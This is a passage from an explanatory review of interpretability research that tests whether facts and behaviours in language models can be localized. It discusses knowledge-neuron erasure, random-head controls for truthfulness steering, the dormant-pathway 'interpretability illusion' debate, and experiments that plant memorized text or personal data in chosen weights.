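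Their erasure experiment is better evidence. They set the weights of the neurons found with one wording to zero and checked whether the model also lost the fact under other wordings. They then erased the neurons found with all the wordings together. The table gives the success rate on the other wordings, and its last column shows how much the second kind of erasure raised perplexity on ordinary text.

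| Model | Consistent facts, one wording's neurons | Inconsistent facts, one wording's neurons | Inconsistent facts, all wordings' neurons | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 202% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 150% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasure worked on the original wording in 34% of cases but on other wordings in only 4%. Since erasing adds no new answer, the model evidently had other ways to reach the old one. Erasing the neurons for every wording removed more of the fact but badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for these facts, knowledge neurons belong to the query rather than the fact. They add that attention selects which neurons a query uses, because weakening the strongest attention scores lowered the activation of that query's neurons but hardly affected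 other neurons.

The neurons may differ between wordings because the ones that change deal with the phrasing while the fact is stored elsewhere, as Wu and colleagues suggested for the extra neurons in their own counts. Or the model may store several copies of the fact. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* favours the second explanation and adds that the duplicate sets of neurons also help store other facts, which would explain why erasing all of them does so much harm.

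Chen and colleagues don't give up on neurons, which they consider the most natural unit to study and the easiest to test. They propose choosing neurons whose attribution scores are high on average across wordings and vary little between them:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's mean score over the wordings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Erasing these neurons for inconsistent facts raised the success rate on other wordings from 0.09 to 0.40 in GPT-2 and from 0.04 to 0.30 in Llama 3, while perplexity rose by only about 10%. Some of the neurons therefore matter under several wordings, so it is too strong to say that they belong to the query. But in Llama 3 the erasure still failed on about 70% of the reworded prompts.

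## Edits at random places and tests with a known answer

In terms of odds, a successful edit supports the claim that a fact is stored here, and not elsewhere, as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{here}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{elsewhere}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{here})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{elsewhere})}\times\frac{P(\text{here})}{P(\text{elsewhere})}.$$

Suppose edits work 99% of the time where a fact is stored. If they work 20% of the time elsewhere, one success multiplies the odds that the fact is stored at the edited place by about five, but if they work 96% of the time elsewhere, it multiplies those odds by only 1.03. Comparing the edited model with the unedited one doesn't measure the success rate elsewhere.

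Researchers can estimate that rate by making edits at random places, or they can plant information in known weights and check whether a method finds it. Random edits are a fair control only if they have a real chance of working, which was doubtful for Dai and colleagues' random neurons.

### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

Wang and Veitch built such a control for inference-time intervention, a published method that makes a model's answers more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

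The method gives the model questions with true and false answers and records the output of every head. It trains a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the head's output while the model writes. Wang and Veitch scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so that a model couldn't do well by giving evasive answers.

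They first made the same kind of edit at 16 random heads, and repeated this 16 times with new random heads. Editing the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The original study had also found that editing every head worked no better than editing the selected 16. By the usual standards, this was good evidence that those heads hold truthfulness.

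Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the model to prefer the true answer in each pair, but let training change only a rank-one addition to each attention layer's output matrix. If $h$ is the hidden state after the layer, the edit makes it

$$h' = h + (a\cdot o)\sum_{j\in S} W_j b_j.$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $W_j$ is the part of the matrix that writes head $j$'s output into the hidden state, and $S$ is the set of heads being edited. Training finds the vectors $a$ and $b_j$. Each $b_j$ replaces the fixed difference between averages, and $a\cdot o$ sets the edit's strength for each input.

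At the 16 selected heads, the best edit did about as well as training all the heads, and much better than the original method. But the best edits at the random heads, which had done so badly before, were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the result for all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

The first control was misleading because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edit. When a head's outputs for true and false answers differ consistently, the probe is accurate and the difference between the average outputs is a clear direction. Where the probe does badly, that difference is mostly noise, and adding noise does little. The original edit would therefore work better on the selected heads even if editing many others could make the model just as truthful.

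The experiment doesn't show that location is irrelevant, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short of the best result. The edits are also not fully local, because only where they write is restricted. The term $a\cdot o$ reads from all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at one head can use information from the others. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter for what the model "knows" even if they are not special for controlling what it writes, but they caution that this is not rigorous evidence.

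### What carries over to single facts

These results concern truthfulness, a general tendency that affects answers to many questions, and a model may be easy to push towards it from many places. An edit to the Space Needle's location has to change answers about the Space Needle without changing answers about other towers, which may be harder to do from a random place. The experiment also changed attention heads, while ROME changes an MLP layer. So the success rate at random heads can't be used as an estimate for fact edits.

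Wang and Veitch conclude more broadly that successful edits by themselves can't provide evidence of location, whatever the behaviour. Their example does show that even a near-perfect edit may give no evidence of location. Comparing edits at different places can still be informative, though. If the best edits had failed at every random head, that would have been evidence that the behaviour was located in the selected heads.

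The lesson that controls need an edit designed for each place still applies. ROME's layer sweep largely meets this standard, because ROME searches for a new value at every layer. A weak control is therefore unlikely to explain the near-uniform success that Hase and colleagues found across layers.

### How an edit can work through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda use a tiny network to show how an intervention can succeed without touching the part that does the work. The network takes in a number $x$, computes three hidden values, and returns a weighted sum of them:

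$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the number from the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to act as if it were 5. The researcher compares the hidden states for the two inputs, $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$, and copies the difference only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. This adds 2 to each of the first two values, so the hidden state becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, as intended, although the third value hasn't changed. The edit works because the first value depends on the input and the second affects the output.

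The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary. They studied an MLP layer that earlier work had found made no significant contribution to the task. Changing the layer's activity along one direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured by the logit difference. The reduction was 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Copying the whole layer's activity slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

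They also replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a strong effect. ROME's layer sweep had no such control. The random-weights experiment used a task about names, though, so it isn't a direct test of fact editing.

Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways to be common because a pathway needs only two directions in an MLP layer's activity. The first can change the answer, and it exists because the layer's second matrix can produce an output in any direction. The second is silent, but the layer's activity along it differs between the inputs. Such a direction is likely to exist because the activity reflects whatever information is in the hidden state. Neither direction requires the layer to have stored the fact.

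A rank-one edit can combine the two in the weights. The researchers proved that for any swap along one direction between two prompts, there is a rank-one edit that makes the same change at the edited token. When they made these edits permanently, the model's predictions were almost the same as under the temporary swaps. They also found that, conversely, such swaps can approximate ROME's edits.

### The reply from Wu and colleagues

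In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. They had developed the search method that the 2023 study used to find its directions. They argue that such a direction is a real fact about the network, which an interpretability method should be able to find.

Their first argument is that the test for an illusion can reject a correct direction. The test removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the effect disappears. They apply it to the third hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the number. The direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into an ineffective part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Copying the difference along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify this direction as an illusion.

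That result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. A footnote in the reply says that the original code rescales it, and that this makes the apparent illusion worse. The calculation gives the opposite result, because with the remainder rescaled to length 1, the output is exactly 5 and the right direction passes. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes, because a network with a single output has only one effective direction. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real MLP layer, which has hundreds of outputs.

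Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on this calculation. Real activations vary in directions that don't affect the output, so an ordinary representation may well have an ineffective part too. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this, since the misleading direction looks like the genuine one when their network is described in rotated coordinates. They reply that attention heads and MLP layers do different jobs in a language model, so a description that mixes them explains less.

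In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 Small. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly about 92% of the time. They count this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task like this, and that three components with an effect this size would together change the answer.

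Wu and colleagues object that, for facts, the 2023 study fitted each direction to a single pair, such as the locations of two buildings, and never tested it on others. Such a direction may only return the second building's answer. They propose fitting each direction to many facts and testing it on new ones.

This is a fair objection to using the method to discover how a model represents locations, but it also applies to ROME. ROME fits its value to one fact at a time too, so its success is equally poor evidence of how the model normally recalls that fact.

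### Planting text in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested finding information separately from editing it. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in all the MLP layers and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a localization method should find.

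They tested five methods of scoring neurons. Integrated gradients is the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time, and the activation method combines a neuron's activity with the length of its value vector. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from work on shrinking networks, learn which neurons the model can do without while still reproducing the sentence. The table gives the percentage of planted neurons each method found when it could pick as many neurons as the researchers had planted.

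| Method | GPT-2 XL, 1% planted | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% planted | Pythia 6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7 | 47.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 19.3 | 35.4 | 48.5 |
| Zero-out | 4.1 | 14.3 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3 | 13.8 | 29.3 |
| Activation | 2.1 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All five methods beat chance, most by a wide margin. But when the researchers planted a sentence in 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, about six in seven of the neurons picked by integrated gradients were wrong. When they planted it in 1% of neurons, more than 95% of the picks were wrong. Because the method does this badly when the answer is known, a short list of knowledge neurons for a naturally learned fact needs independent support.

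Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may understate the methods' accuracy, because the model might not need every neuron they trained. They suggest this may be why scores were higher when they planted a sentence in fewer neurons. They also assume that the information is in MLP layers, and they use sentences memorized word for word, which they distinguish from knowledge that survives rewording. They did not test causal tracing, so the results don't directly test the claim about middle layers.

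### Selectivity in text that models learned by themselves

A second test used passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, such as quotations, poems and software licences. The researchers found 505 of these for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. In every layer except the lowest, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that a method ranked highest for one passage. They then measured how many tokens the model still got right in that passage and in the others. They switched neurons off rather than editing them because editing gives much more freedom to produce a chosen result in the wrong place.

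The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target passage | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-out | −46.1 | −4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
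| Random choice | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The selected neurons clearly matter more for the target than for other passages, but none of the methods isolates one passage. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected lowered accuracy on the target about four times as much as on the average other passage. There were about 500 other passages, so most of the total damage fell outside the target. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. If the model shares neurons in this way, no method could do much better.

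Chang and colleagues also compared switching off neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading them out removed more of the target passage than using any single layer except the lowest, where the damage extended to all passages. They conclude that memorized text is spread over many layers. But the scores are averages over passages, so they would look similar if each passage were concentrated in a different layer.

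### Planting personal data in individual weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used planted information to test methods that make models forget. They argue that agreement between two localization methods doesn't show that either is right, so they decided where the information would go before the model saw it.

They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. The methods then had to make the model forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

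Boglioni and colleagues scored location by the probability that a weight holding the unwanted data shows more sign of targeted change than a weight chosen from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. The main results concern email addresses in the smaller model. SimNPO, which trains the model against the unwanted answers, made the model forget almost as well as a method that was given the weights to change. But SimNPO scored only 0.515 for location, while that method scored 0.915. So SimNPO could stop the model from giving an answer while hardly favouring the weights that held it.

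AlphaEdit, the descendant of ROME and MEMIT, forgot least and scored close to chance for location. Its location score is weak evidence about how it treats naturally learned facts, because it could hardly have targeted the planted weights. It changes matrices in a few layers, while those weights were scattered at random through almost the whole network.

The researchers then trained the models further on other personal data and asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. Models treated with AlphaEdit revealed a large share of the addresses, those treated with SimNPO revealed fewer, and those treated with the informed method revealed the fewest. Changing the right weights made forgetting more durable in this case, as Guo and colleagues had found with athletes' sports. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO worked as well as the informed method. Boglioni and colleagues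 acknowledge that they trained their model to store information locally, and that an ordinary model may not store it so locally.
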